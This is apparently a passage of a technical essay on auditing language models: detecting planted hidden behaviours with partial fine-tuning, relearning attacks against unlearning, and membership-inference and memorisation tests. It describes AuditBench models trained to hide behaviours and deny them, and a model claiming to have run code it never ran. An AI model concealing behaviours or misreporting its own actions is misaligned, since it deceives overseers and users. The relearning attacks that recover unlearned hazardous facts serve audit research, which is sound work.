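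These controls are not quite neutral, because they were trained to behave well under the same prompt that triggered the others. Part of the gap may therefore come from extra resistance in the controls. Another experiment avoids this problem by training each of the five misbehaving models on all five behaviours. With 5% of the parameters, four models recovered nearly all of their own behaviour, but not the behaviours of the others. The fifth, which had left tasks unfinished, did not recover its own behaviour as well, and neither did any other model learn it well. If each model's own behaviour were no easier to learn than the rest, it would come first in at least four of the five models about once in 150 times, so the result provides about 7 bits of evidence.

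Kane and colleagues next used AuditBench, a collection of models that other researchers had trained from Qwen3-14B to have hidden behaviours and not to confess to them. They decided in advance that a model would qualify only if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B did. Seven of 13 models qualified.

This time the 200 training examples showed a related behaviour instead of the hidden one. For a model sceptical about AI legislation, for example, the training responses dismissed safety reviews and urged rapid deployment. All seven models picked up the related behaviour more readily than the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly with 10% to 20% of the parameters. An auditor can evidently succeed without exact examples, at least when the hidden behaviour is strong. The six models Kane and colleagues excluded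 might have been harder cases.

The last experiments concerned behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, tends to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation. Training with 15% to 25% of the parameters recovered the level of distress that full training produced in Gemma, but did not do so in two control models of similar size. In a second comparison, Gemma needed only 5% to learn distress but at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or fill its responses with references to birds. Since the figure for distress differed between the two comparisons, the fraction probably means little on its own.

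In an earlier large automated search for prompts that make models behave strangely, Chowdhury and colleagues found some that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. Before fine-tuning, the model showed no sign of inventing code runs on Kane and colleagues' own test prompts. With 5% of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for inventing code runs and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

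The behaviours may also differ in how hard they are to teach. Claiming to have run code changes a sentence or two of an otherwise normal response, whereas developers usually train models not to abuse users or recommend drugs. A control model without the habit would help test this. If it also scored about 0.6 for code runs and zero for the rest, the result would reflect the difficulty of the behaviours and not a hidden tendency. An auditor could also choose control behaviours whose training examples have about the same surprisal under a reference model.

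### Why too few parameters, or all of them, show nothing

If training updates too few parameters, no model learns the behaviour, and every score stays close to zero. If it updates all of them, models with and without the hidden behaviour both learn it within the 100 steps, and $R$ is 1 by definition. The models differ only when the fraction of parameters updated is between these extremes. This is probably because each parameter can move only a little in 100 steps, so the fraction limits how far training can change the responses. A model that is already close to the behaviour learns it with fewer updated parameters.

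All the method's evidence comes from the controls, not from a limit on the information that training can inject. In a 40-million-parameter adapter, 5% is two million parameters, which can hold 32 million bits at 16 bits each. That is far more than any of these behaviours requires, so a count of bits would show a large deficit for every model.

Because the useful fraction varies between behaviours, the auditor should decide in advance which fractions to compare. Trying eight fractions and reporting the one with the widest gap cancels up to 3 bits of evidence. The auditor should also report the scores behind each ratio, because a score of 4 out of 8 gives the same $R$ as 40 out of 80 but could easily be noise.

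Kane and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They tested only a few behaviours, have not established how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a hidden behaviour, and have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour and have examples of it, and it is unclear how closely the examples must resemble the actual behaviour. A positive result does not show what triggers the behaviour.

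### Which behaviours count as already present

A language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some probability, so in principle it can already produce almost anything. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) therefore defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice, with limited sampling, search and training. Training is elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creation if it enlarges the set. The boundary depends on the original model, the decoding rule, how responses are checked and the computing budget.

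Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000. An auditor who samples once will probably conclude that the model cannot solve the problem. An auditor who samples 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing a solution, and would then describe any later improvement as elicitation.

Reinforcement learning can make such a rare success common. In the usual form, which penalises departures from the original probabilities $p_0$, the ideal result of training is

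$$q(y\mid x)\propto p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Rewards multiply the odds that the model started with. Raising a success from odds of 1 to 999 to even odds takes a factor of 999, or about 10 bits. But no reward can raise a probability of zero, and in practice none can reinforce a success that never comes up during training.

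Some solutions are too rare to find by sampling complete responses. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, a complete solution comes up once in 10 billion attempts. If a checker approves each step before the model continues, about 100 draws are enough, as with the canary that an auditor assembles digit by digit. The checker supplies the same 33 bits whether it checks complete solutions or individual steps, but Li and Liu place step-by-step cases closer to creation because the checker changes how the model reaches the solution.

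Whether an auditor finds Qwen3.6's invented code runs depends on the budget. An ordinary set of test prompts did not reveal them, but an automated search did. A claim that a model already had an ability should therefore include the budget, for example by saying that the model succeeded in 3 of 10,000 attempts before training.

Li and Liu propose accessible support as a diagnostic concept but give no unique way to measure it. An auditor can still test for an ability by sampling the original model many times before fine-tuning it, using prompts that do not contain the answers. If the ability appears in those samples, it cannot have come from the fine-tuning.

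## Testing on facts the attacker did not have

An adapter or a soft prompt can carry far more bits than most targets contain, so its channel limit rarely shows that the model contributed anything. The source limit can still show this if the attacker knows nothing about the facts being tested. An auditor can meet this condition by optimising the attack on one set of facts and scoring it only on facts that the first set does not help to predict.

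Suppose a model has been trained to forget the random birth years of 100 invented people. An auditor then trains it on 80 of the years, and the model gives the other 20 correctly. The auditor's training may have injected the 80 years, but it contained no information about the other 20, so the model must have retained those.

### Splitting the facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this idea into a test of unlearning. Earlier tests often measured how quickly a model relearned the deleted facts, but they had no reliable baseline for how quickly a model that had truly lost the facts would learn them. Their procedure has five steps:

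1. Choose facts that nobody could realistically guess from one another or from the rest of the training data. Whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949 is such a fact. That it is less than a million years old is not.
2. Divide the facts at random into a training part, $T$, and a test part, $V$.
3. Apply the unlearning method to both parts.
4. Train the unlearned model on $T$ only.
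5. Measure its accuracy on $V$.

Unlearning has to cover both $T$ and $V$ because the attack works by undoing it. If the method only suppressed the facts, training that brings back $T$ may also bring back $V$.

If the model $f$ holds no information about $V$ before the attack, the attack can inject at most $I(V;T\mid f)$ bits about $V$. This bound is zero if the facts are independent, no matter how many parameters the attacker trains.

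In Deeb and Roger's experiments, $T$ had 628 four-option questions and $V$ had 157. The answers to $T$ contain 1,256 bits, four times the 314 bits in the answers to $V$, so the size of the training set could not have ruled out injection. The only remaining way to inject information about $V$ was through the choice of which result to report. They tried six learning rates, measured accuracy on $V$ after each of six passes through the data, and reported the best result. Choosing among these 36 results adds at most 5.2 bits, and they could have avoided adding any by using a third set of facts to choose.

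### What came back in 2024

Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts:

- Years: major events of the 20th century and when they happened.
- MMLU: questions from the general knowledge test, with different groups of subjects in $T$ and $V$.
- WMDP-Deduped: questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, without those that overlapped.
- Random Birthdays: invented names with random birth years, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

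They tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference makes the unwanted text less probable while training normally on text the model should keep. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disrupts the model's activations on unwanted text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. In the main results, accuracy on the material the model should keep fell by no more than 5%.

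Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after training on $T$, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. It was at least 88% for all three methods on the three sets of facts the model had learned in pretraining. Dividing by the retrained original's accuracy is a sensible precaution, because both models get the same practice with the question format.

However, the rate gives credit for lucky guesses. If the original model scores 65%, a model that has lost everything and guesses blindly still has a recovery rate of 38%. An 88% recovery rate then means 57.2% accuracy, which looks less complete on other measures:

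| Measure | Original model | Unlearned model after the attack | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 65% | 57.2% | 88% |
| Accuracy above blind guessing | 40 points | 32 points | 80% |
| Information about 157 answers | 80 bits | 53 bits | 66% |

Most of the information remained by any of these measures. The surplus over a blind guesser is about 48 bits after subtracting 5 bits for selection.

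On the random birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, those rates mean an accuracy below 35%. As a control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on $T$. Its best accuracy on $V$ was 31.2%, so the attack recovered little or nothing from the models unlearned with those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would make the facts easier to remove.

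The auditor must choose between random facts and facts the model learned in pretraining. Random facts are certain to be independent, but a model usually has to learn them by fine-tuning, which may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for pretrained facts. Pretrained facts are more realistic, but some may help to predict others.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the test could find facts they knew to be hidden. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by training only the second half. The first half therefore still held everything it had learned. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and training on $T$ brought it back to 83%. The model had to keep other people's birthdays during unlearning, so it could not have learned to refuse all birthday questions.

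### Newer unlearning methods

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, suggest why training on some facts brings back others. By comparing weight changes for different facts, they estimated that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" would disrupt "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the Paris fact itself. Much of the damage is evidently to general concepts such as "capital", which an attacker can repair by training on any facts that use them.

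They therefore remove the components that many texts share before computing each unlearning update, and stop when the loss on ordinary text has risen by 0.1%. They report that this lowered accuracy after the attack over 30 times as much as the best earlier method they tried. The ratio is so large mainly because the earlier method had little effect. Accuracy on their biology questions could fall by only about 40 points before reaching chance, so the earlier method must have lowered it by little more than one point.

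Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, combined CIR with a similar idea of their own, minor component unlearning (MCU). It removes the dominant directions of the model's activations from the unlearning objective, so that training changes the less common ones. Both build on MLP Breaking, Sondej and Yang's method of disrupting the outputs of the MLP layers. These are the accuracies on $V$ after training Llama 3.1 8B on $T$:

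| Unlearning method | Years | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model, no attack) | 68.4% | 64.0% | 57.6% |
| RMU | 64.3% | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 51.5% | 58.8% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 39.4% | 29.7% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 30.9% | 26.4% | 31.6% |

The last row is close to the 25% expected from blind guessing, and the model's general knowledge score fell by only about one point. The WMDP figures may be rough, because Xiao and colleagues followed Sondej and Yang's filtering, which leaves only 144 biology questions. A fifth of those is 29 questions, on which a blind guesser's score typically varies by eight points.

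*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a third method, which unlearns blocks of layers separately so that changes in a few layers cannot mask knowledge that remains in the others. On Years, accuracy after the attack was 36.0%, compared with 50.6% to 68.3% for five older methods. Guo and colleagues also got a different result on Random Birthdays, where the attack raised accuracy from 23.5% to 87.2% after unlearning by gradient ascent. Fine-tuned facts are therefore not always easy to remove.

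A score near chance does not prove that a method erased the facts. Deeb and Roger warn that their attack would probably fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because repairing $T$ would then not restore $V$. MCU may do something close to this. Xiao and colleagues say the directions it changes hold information specific to individual samples, and argue that an attacker's training signals along those directions tend to cancel out across examples. That would explain the low scores even if some facts survived. They mostly tested attacks that retrain the model, so a different kind of attack would be a useful next test.

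### When some facts help to predict others

The held-out test is valid only if training on $T$ does not raise accuracy on $V$ for a model that never learned either part. Deeb and Roger report a control for this only on Random Birthdays. The condition is hard to check for pretrained facts, because any model capable enough to serve as a control has probably also been trained on text about, for example, the World Health Organization.

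With smaller models, researchers can train the control from scratch. *UNO* (2025), a study of unlearning in image generators, compares each unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten class, after training both on the same 20 examples of that class. On a dataset of faces, the unlearned models produced 1.3 to 1.5 times as many images of the forgotten class as the control did. On handwritten digits, they produced fewer. Each figure comes from a single run with 128 images, but the comparison separates what a model retained from what it could learn from the 20 examples.

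Feng and colleagues showed that the condition can fail on TOFU. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of TOFU's 200 invented authors, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Microsoft released Phi-1.5 before the TOFU data existed, so the model's original training data cannot have included any of these authors. Accuracy on the held-out questions still rose significantly, even though training on questions about some invented people should not have helped with questions about others.

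Feng and colleagues report the accuracies for 0, 100, 200 and 500 training questions only on a graph, with a scale marked from 47.5% to 60%, so the rise was probably no more than about 13 points. But if the questions have four options, going from 47.5% to 60% takes 0.23 bits per question, or 35 bits on a test of 157 questions. That is a large part of the 48-bit surplus calculated above.

The scale also implies that Phi-1.5 got nearly half the questions right before any training, so a blind guesser is a poor reference here.

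Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in TOFU. They describe the questions as being about distinct people, but there are ten questions per author. If they drew the 500 training questions at random from the 2,000, the training set would have included at least one question about roughly 189 of the 200 authors. Part of the rise could then come from learning about the people in the test questions. Assigning all of an author's questions to either $T$ or $V$ prevents this.

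General practice can also raise the score. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, a 2025 paper on a new unlearning method, most older methods brought accuracy on the unlearned questions below 40%, compared with 35% for blind guessing. Training for five passes on similar but distinct questions raised it to about 50%. The same training also improved accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep, so some of the rise may have had nothing to do with unlearned facts.

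Training data unrelated to the target facts is less likely to leak them into the model. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) took unlearned models that scored 0% on the forgotten facts and trained them further on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. Most of the models recovered some of the target knowledge. An attack like this may recover less than one that trains on related facts, but what it recovers is harder to attribute to the training data.

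### Prompts that learned from the training facts

The same problem had already appeared in research on optimised prompts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, used fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___" to study how many facts BERT had learned. They trained a soft prompt for each of 41 relations, such as place of birth, on up to 1,000 facts per relation, and tested it on different facts. Accuracy was 48.6% with the soft prompts, compared with 31.1% with handwritten prompts.

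Zhong and colleagues found that the training facts alone predicted many of the test facts, even though knowing where Dante was born seems no help in guessing where John Donne was born. Correct answers on the test facts therefore don't necessarily show that BERT knew more than the handwritten prompts had revealed. Always giving the most common training answer for each relation scored 17.3%. A simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's name scored 24.6%, because it learned, for example, that organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

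An attack can inject patterns like these with very little information. "Antarctica" was the right answer to 705 (72%) of the 975 test questions about continents. Picking one word from BERT's vocabulary takes about 15 bits, so a prompt that conveys this word can get those 705 questions right without using any facts about the places stored in BERT.

To find out whether prompts really exploited such patterns, Zhong and colleagues optimised them on a copy of BERT with random weights, which cannot have known any facts. They used a slightly smaller test set for this comparison:

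| Prompt | Trained BERT | BERT with random weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft prompt | 50.8% | 19.9% |
| Optimised hard prompt | 44.6% | 0.0% |

The 19.9% must have come from the training facts. The remaining 31 points of the 50.8% don't measure BERT's contribution, because BERT may also have stored some of the facts that the patterns predict, and a prompt may exploit the patterns better on a trained model than on a random one.

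The hard prompts are an example of the second problem. On the trained model, the hard prompts for six relations produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. One that was supposed to find the position a person had held produced "bishop" for everyone. Yet the hard prompts scored zero on the random model, which would suggest that they had learned nothing from the training facts. A random network is evidently too hard to steer with ordinary tokens to reveal this kind of leak. A capable model that has never seen the facts is a better control, and such models exist for invented facts.

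Zhong and colleagues also sorted the test facts by whether any of three models fitted only to the training facts could predict them. Soft prompts beat handwritten ones by 34 points on the 10,546 facts that at least one model could predict, and by 9 points on the other 23,493. The 9-point lead is better evidence that soft prompts brought out facts BERT had stored, though a stronger model might still have predicted some of those 23,493 facts from the training set.

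### A checklist of leaks

Before treating the source limit as zero, an auditor should check for at least four leaks:

- Shared answer patterns. Fit a simple classifier to the questions and answers in $T$ and test it on $V$. If it beats chance, rebalance the answers or score only the questions it gets wrong. Then train a capable model that lacks the facts on $T$, since it may find patterns that the classifier misses.

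- Overlapping documents. Two questions can depend on the same passage, person or event. WMDP, for example, has two nearly identical questions about one program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Deeb and Roger removed questions that required a skill rather than a fact, along with pairs whose wording was too similar, which left 785 of 3,260. Even random data needs this check. An early version of Random Birthdays accidentally contained a few names twice, with different birthdays, and the attack then recovered the unlearned birthdays. Once every name was unique, it mostly failed for two of the three methods. It is unclear why a few duplicates mattered so much, since they did not supply the right answers.

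- A shared format. Training on $T$ can teach a model to handle multiple-choice questions, and Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to need fewer examples when its format matched that of the unlearning data. As a control, train the unlearned model on equally many questions in the same format about another subject. It also helps to score the answers in a second way. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning restored the original accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answers' text.

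- An optimiser that consults the original model. The original model knows the answers to $V$, so an attack that reads its outputs or activations has a second source, as the 100-token prefix attack on WMDP-Bio did. The auditor should run the attack without access to the original model. The same applies to any other model that helps to write the training examples, because it may know the facts in $V$ and mention them.

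## Telling memorised text from predictable text

Ruling out injection shows that the model supplied the text, but not that the text was in its training data. A model can also produce a match from grammar, cliché and common knowledge. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data.

The simplest method calls an item a member of the training data if its surprisal under the model is low. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this on an image classifier they had trained on half of a set of 50,000 pictures. The method was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest surprisal, where it should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. Some pictures, like some sentences, have low surprisal under any competent model, whether or not it trained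 on them.

### Membership as a likelihood ratio

Carlini and colleagues therefore compare an item's surprisal with what it would be for similar models that did or did not train on the item. Their likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) has four steps:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, some with the item and some without it.
2. Measure the item's surprisal under each of them.
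3. Fit a normal distribution to the surprisals from each group.
4. Measure the item's surprisal $\ell$ under the target model, and divide its probability density in one group by its density in the other:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained on the item})}{p(\ell \mid \text{not trained on the item})}.$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if the fitted curves are right, no other test based on the same measurement finds more members at the same false-positive rate. An "offline" version needs less compute because it uses only models trained without the item. It estimates how rarely they would give the item a surprisal as low as the one observed.

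*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) defines the LiRA score as the logarithm of this ratio. In base 2, the score is the number of bits of evidence for membership, and each bit doubles the odds. Suppose a passage has an average surprisal of 150 bits under models that never saw it and 140 bits under models that did, with a standard deviation of 5 bits in both groups. The target model gives it 138 bits. Then

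$$\log_2\Lambda = \frac{(138-150)^2-(138-140)^2}{2\cdot 5^2\cdot\ln 2} = 4.0 \text{ bits}.$$

If half of such passages were in the training data, there is now a 94% chance that this one was. If only one in 1,000 was, the chance is still under 2%.

These 4 bits are evidence about membership, whereas the 12-bit drop in surprisal measures how much better the model predicts the passage. If models differed less from one another, with a standard deviation of 1 bit, the formula would give 101 bits of evidence for the same drop. Most of that figure would depend on the normal curve being accurate far beyond any observed value. An auditor who only ranks the target among 256 models trained without the passage can get at most $\log_2 257 \approx 8$ bits.

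If the fitted curves are right, a model that never trained on the item scores $k$ bits or more with probability at most $2^{-k}$, the same bound as for a surplus. This is because the density without the item is at most $2^{-k}$ times the density with it wherever the ratio is at least $2^k$.

Carlini and colleagues also changed how researchers report results. They recommend reporting how many members a test finds when it wrongly flags at most, say, 0.1% of non-members. Average accuracy does not distinguish a test that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else from one that is right 50.05% of the time about anyone, though only the first reliably identifies anybody. By their measure, LiRA found ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

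### Results on language models

Researchers still treat LiRA as the main benchmark among attacks that use reference models, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). But Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) that earlier evaluations often overstated LiRA's success by attacking models that were overconfident about their training examples.

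The largest test on language models comes from Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a fixed collection of web text. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random text from a model's training half scores higher than a random text from the other half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

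With a typical amount of training, 20 tokens per parameter in a single pass, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size. It was 0.699 for the model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the one with a billion. Repeating the training data made the attack easier, and training a 140-million-parameter model for ten passes raised the AUC to 0.797.

Even the highest scores were weak evidence of membership. Of the 1,000 examples that LiRA ranked highest for a 140-million-parameter model after one pass, 713 were members. Members and non-members were equally common in the collection, so a place in the top 1,000 raises the odds of membership from even to about 2.5 to 1, a gain of 1.3 bits.

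Morris and colleagues fitted a scaling law for the simpler test that uses only surprisal. They measure success by the F1 score, which combines the share of members found with the share of positive calls that are right, and here 0.5 means guessing. In terms of the number of training tokens per parameter, $r$, their fit for 64-token sequences is roughly

$$F_1 \approx \frac12\left(1+\frac{1.34}{1+e^{\,0.52r-1.13}}\right).$$

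(Anyone who uses the published formula should note that its ratio of capacity to data appears to be upside down. As printed, it predicts near-perfect detection with unlimited training data.)

They tested the law by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three amounts of text. The law predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, and the measured scores were 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55. On a smaller model, the middle prediction was 0.09 too high. At 100 tokens per parameter, a ratio they say all current models reach or exceed, the law predicts a score of 0.5.

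Storage capacity helps explain this. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 0.1 bits per 50-token passage. A test that recognises every training passage and wrongly accepts only 1% of other passages needs at least $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits per training passage, so no test could do this for the average passage.

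Better tests or easier items could still beat the law's prediction. It predicts guessing at 20 tokens per parameter, but LiRA reached an AUC of nearly 0.7 on some models at that ratio. Texts also differ widely from the average, since a model may store a great deal about a passage that appears thousands of times and nothing about most others.

### Why proof needs random assignment

Outsiders usually cannot retrain a company's model without a particular text to test whether the company trained on it. Many studies have instead compared older text, which the model may have seen, with text published after its training data ended. Hayes and colleagues criticise this design because newer text differs in other ways, such as its subjects and vocabulary. Attacks evaluated this way have reached an AUC of about 0.8, but they often barely beat guessing when researchers choose at random which texts to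 include in training.

Random assignment makes it possible to tell memorised text from predictable text. Suppose an author writes two random strings for each of 1,000 web pages, tosses a coin to decide which one to publish, and keeps the other secret. If a model wasn't trained on the pages, each published string has a 50% chance of having lower surprisal than its secret counterpart. The exposure metric applies the same logic to a single canary.

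This design can also combine weak signals. If the published string wins 55.3% of the time, a single pair provides almost no evidence, but 553 wins out of 1,000 would happen by chance only about once in 2,000 experiments, which is 11 bits of evidence. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar shift in recent work, from single items to whole datasets, because larger models trained for fewer passes leave a weaker signal for each item.

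The author has to toss the coins before publication. Nobody did this for *The Da Vinci Code*, so a test of that book has to rely on text that is only similar.

### A rank test against unseen text

Cooper and colleagues developed a test for this situation. It compares many texts under one model, whereas LiRA compares one text across many models. The suspected text is the candidate, and the controls are $N$ texts that the model cannot have seen. The controls should match the candidate in source, format, length and anything else that affects predictability.

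The auditor fixes the model, the decoding rule, the way of choosing prompts and the score before looking at any results. The score is usually the probability that the model generates the text. After scoring everything, the auditor computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate}}{N+1}.$$

If two of 99 controls score at least as high as the candidate, $\hat p$ is 3/100. The auditor claims memorisation only if $\hat p$ is no greater than a false-positive rate chosen in advance.

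The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that if the model had not seen the candidate, the candidate's score would be one more draw from the same pool as the controls' scores. All ranks among the $N+1$ scores would then be equally likely for the candidate, so its chance of landing in the top $K$ would be $K/(N+1)$, whatever the distribution of scores. Ties count against the candidate, so they can only lower the chance of a false claim.

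With 5,000 controls and a chosen rate of 0.1%, the candidate has to beat the fifth-highest control. Beating all 5,000 is the strongest evidence the test can give without more controls, because, unlike LiRA, it does not extrapolate from a fitted curve.

The 0.1% false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls the auditor might have drawn. For any one set, the true rate is probably between 0.03% and 0.20%. The rate applies to each candidate separately, so an auditor who tests thousands of candidates should expect some false claims.

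Controls that are less predictable than the candidate make the threshold too low and lead to false claims of memorisation, while controls that quote training data make it too high and hide real memorisation. A candidate that fails the test may still be memorised, because another prompt might extract it.

### Short and long endings on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, which has not had instruction training. They drew 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after that data ended. The model received the first 50 tokens of each passage and continued it by greedy decoding.

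| Length of ending | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Evidence from one match (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 2.0 |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 4.2 |

The floor is the rate at which the same procedure would flag passages the model had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent extraction at 10 tokens would therefore be expected even from unseen text. The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the apparent extraction rate to the floor. At 3 bits per token, a 10-token ending has a surprisal of about 30 bits, but reproducing one gives only 2 bits of evidence that the passage was in the training data, because the endings a model reproduces are mostly predictable ones.

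The 0.04% figure is too high because it comes from a single control, which turned out to contain text from before 2024, and because the formula adds one for the candidate.

Greedy decoding gives only a yes or no, so Cooper and colleagues also scored each ending by its probability. To keep false positives to 0.1%, they counted a 10-token ending as memorised only if its probability was above 0.95, but for a 50-token ending the threshold was only about 1 in 110,000. After subtracting the false-positive rate, they could attribute 1.06% of the short endings and 2.64% of the long ones to memorisation. Although the model reproduces far fewer long endings, more memorisation can be detected in them because the model hardly ever gives an unseen long ending a high probability.

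A manual check found that 12 of the 5,000 controls were contaminated with older text. Removing them raised the measured rate of memorisation at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%.

### Four books and their successors

For whole books, Cooper and colleagues paired four titles from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. They computed the probability of every overlapping 50-token window, given the 50 tokens before it. After removing quotations, such as the lines from Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, they set each pair's threshold at the highest probability of any window in the later book, rounded up to a power of ten.

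| Book in the training data | Later book | Threshold | Surprisal at threshold (bits) | Share of book above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | $10^{-21}$ | 70 | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | $10^{-27}$ | 90 | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | $10^{-24}$ | 80 | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | $10^{-24}$ | 80 | almost none |

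The rank test's guarantee does not apply, because overlapping windows from one book are not independent draws from a population. The threshold is the highest score in one later book, and another book by the same author might have produced a higher one. The method does not flag large parts of every older book, though. *Killer Instinct* was in the training data, but only one of its windows scored above the threshold. The other results also hold under a stricter threshold. Raising it by a factor of 100,000, or 16.6 bits, still leaves 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* flagged.

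Sampling alone could not produce most of this text in a practical amount of time. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would need about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing. At 1,000 attempts per second, those attempts would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the matched threshold and that someone could generate within a realistic budget.

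To be likely to appear in 100,000 attempts, a passage needs a probability of at least about 3 in 100,000 per attempt, or a surprisal of no more than 15 bits. In *The Da Vinci Code*, 12.3% of the text meets this threshold word for word, and 18.7% does if up to five tokens may differ. Passages with a surprisal between 15 and 70 bits are memorised but impractical to sample.

The boundary depends on the decoding method as well as the budget. A search that kept 800 promising continuations, using about as much compute as 20 samples, recovered 10.4% of the book exactly, including 1.8% of the book that 100,000 random attempts would probably miss.

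A text's presence in the training data implies even less about whether someone can extract it. Hayes and colleagues found that none of the 713 training examples LiRA ranked highest was practical to extract. The easiest would have taken 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### How a control absorbs injected information

A matched control allows for injection without anyone having to measure it. As a simple model, one can write a passage's surprisal under attack as

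$$\text{surprisal under attack} = u - i - m,$$

where $u$ is its surprisal for a capable model that never saw it, $i$ is the reduction due to information in the prompt, and $m$ is the reduction due to memory. For a control, $m$ is zero. If $u$ and $i$ are about the same for the candidate and the controls, any remaining difference must come from $m$.

Suppose the attack prompts a model with a plot summary, as in the fine-tuning experiment on novels. A 50-token passage normally has a surprisal of 150 bits, and the summary supplies 60 of them. A comparable passage from an unseen book, prompted with a summary written in the same way, has a surprisal of 90 bits. If the passage under test has a surprisal of 40 bits, the 50-bit difference is due to memory. The auditor can calculate this difference without knowing that the summary supplied 60 bits. The repeat prompt is the extreme case, in which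 the prompt supplied all the information in the output.

This works only if the attack helps the controls as much as it helps the candidate. For an optimised prompt, the auditor has to run a separate search for each control, with that control's own text as the target. For plot summaries, the model that writes them may have memorised a famous novel and put more of its exact wording into the summary, which would make $i$ larger for the novel than for the controls.

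The attack must also be weak enough that a memorised passage can score higher than the controls. One soft vector can carry thousands of bits, enough to bring the surprisal of any 50-token passage close to zero. Every control would then score as high as the candidate, and the auditor could not detect even a perfectly memorised passage. The auditor can judge whether this is likely by counting the attack's capacity beforehand.

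Courts face the same problem when a prompt contains part of the disputed text. Cooper and colleagues note that litigants often cite extraction papers but don't always ask whether the evidence came from a valid procedure. The Munich court did not have to decide how much pasted text would make the user responsible for an output, because GEMA's prompts were so simple. The question arises in the American case, where OpenAI complains that *The New York Times* pasted portions of its articles into prompts. A matched comparison could answer the factual part of that dispute, by pasting in openings of the same length from articles published after the model's training and counting how often the model continues them word for word.

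### When no good control exists

The Sherlock Holmes stories have no matched control, because Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another. Cooper and colleagues suggest using a looser comparison, such as other unseen mysteries or English prose in general, and saying clearly that it is looser.

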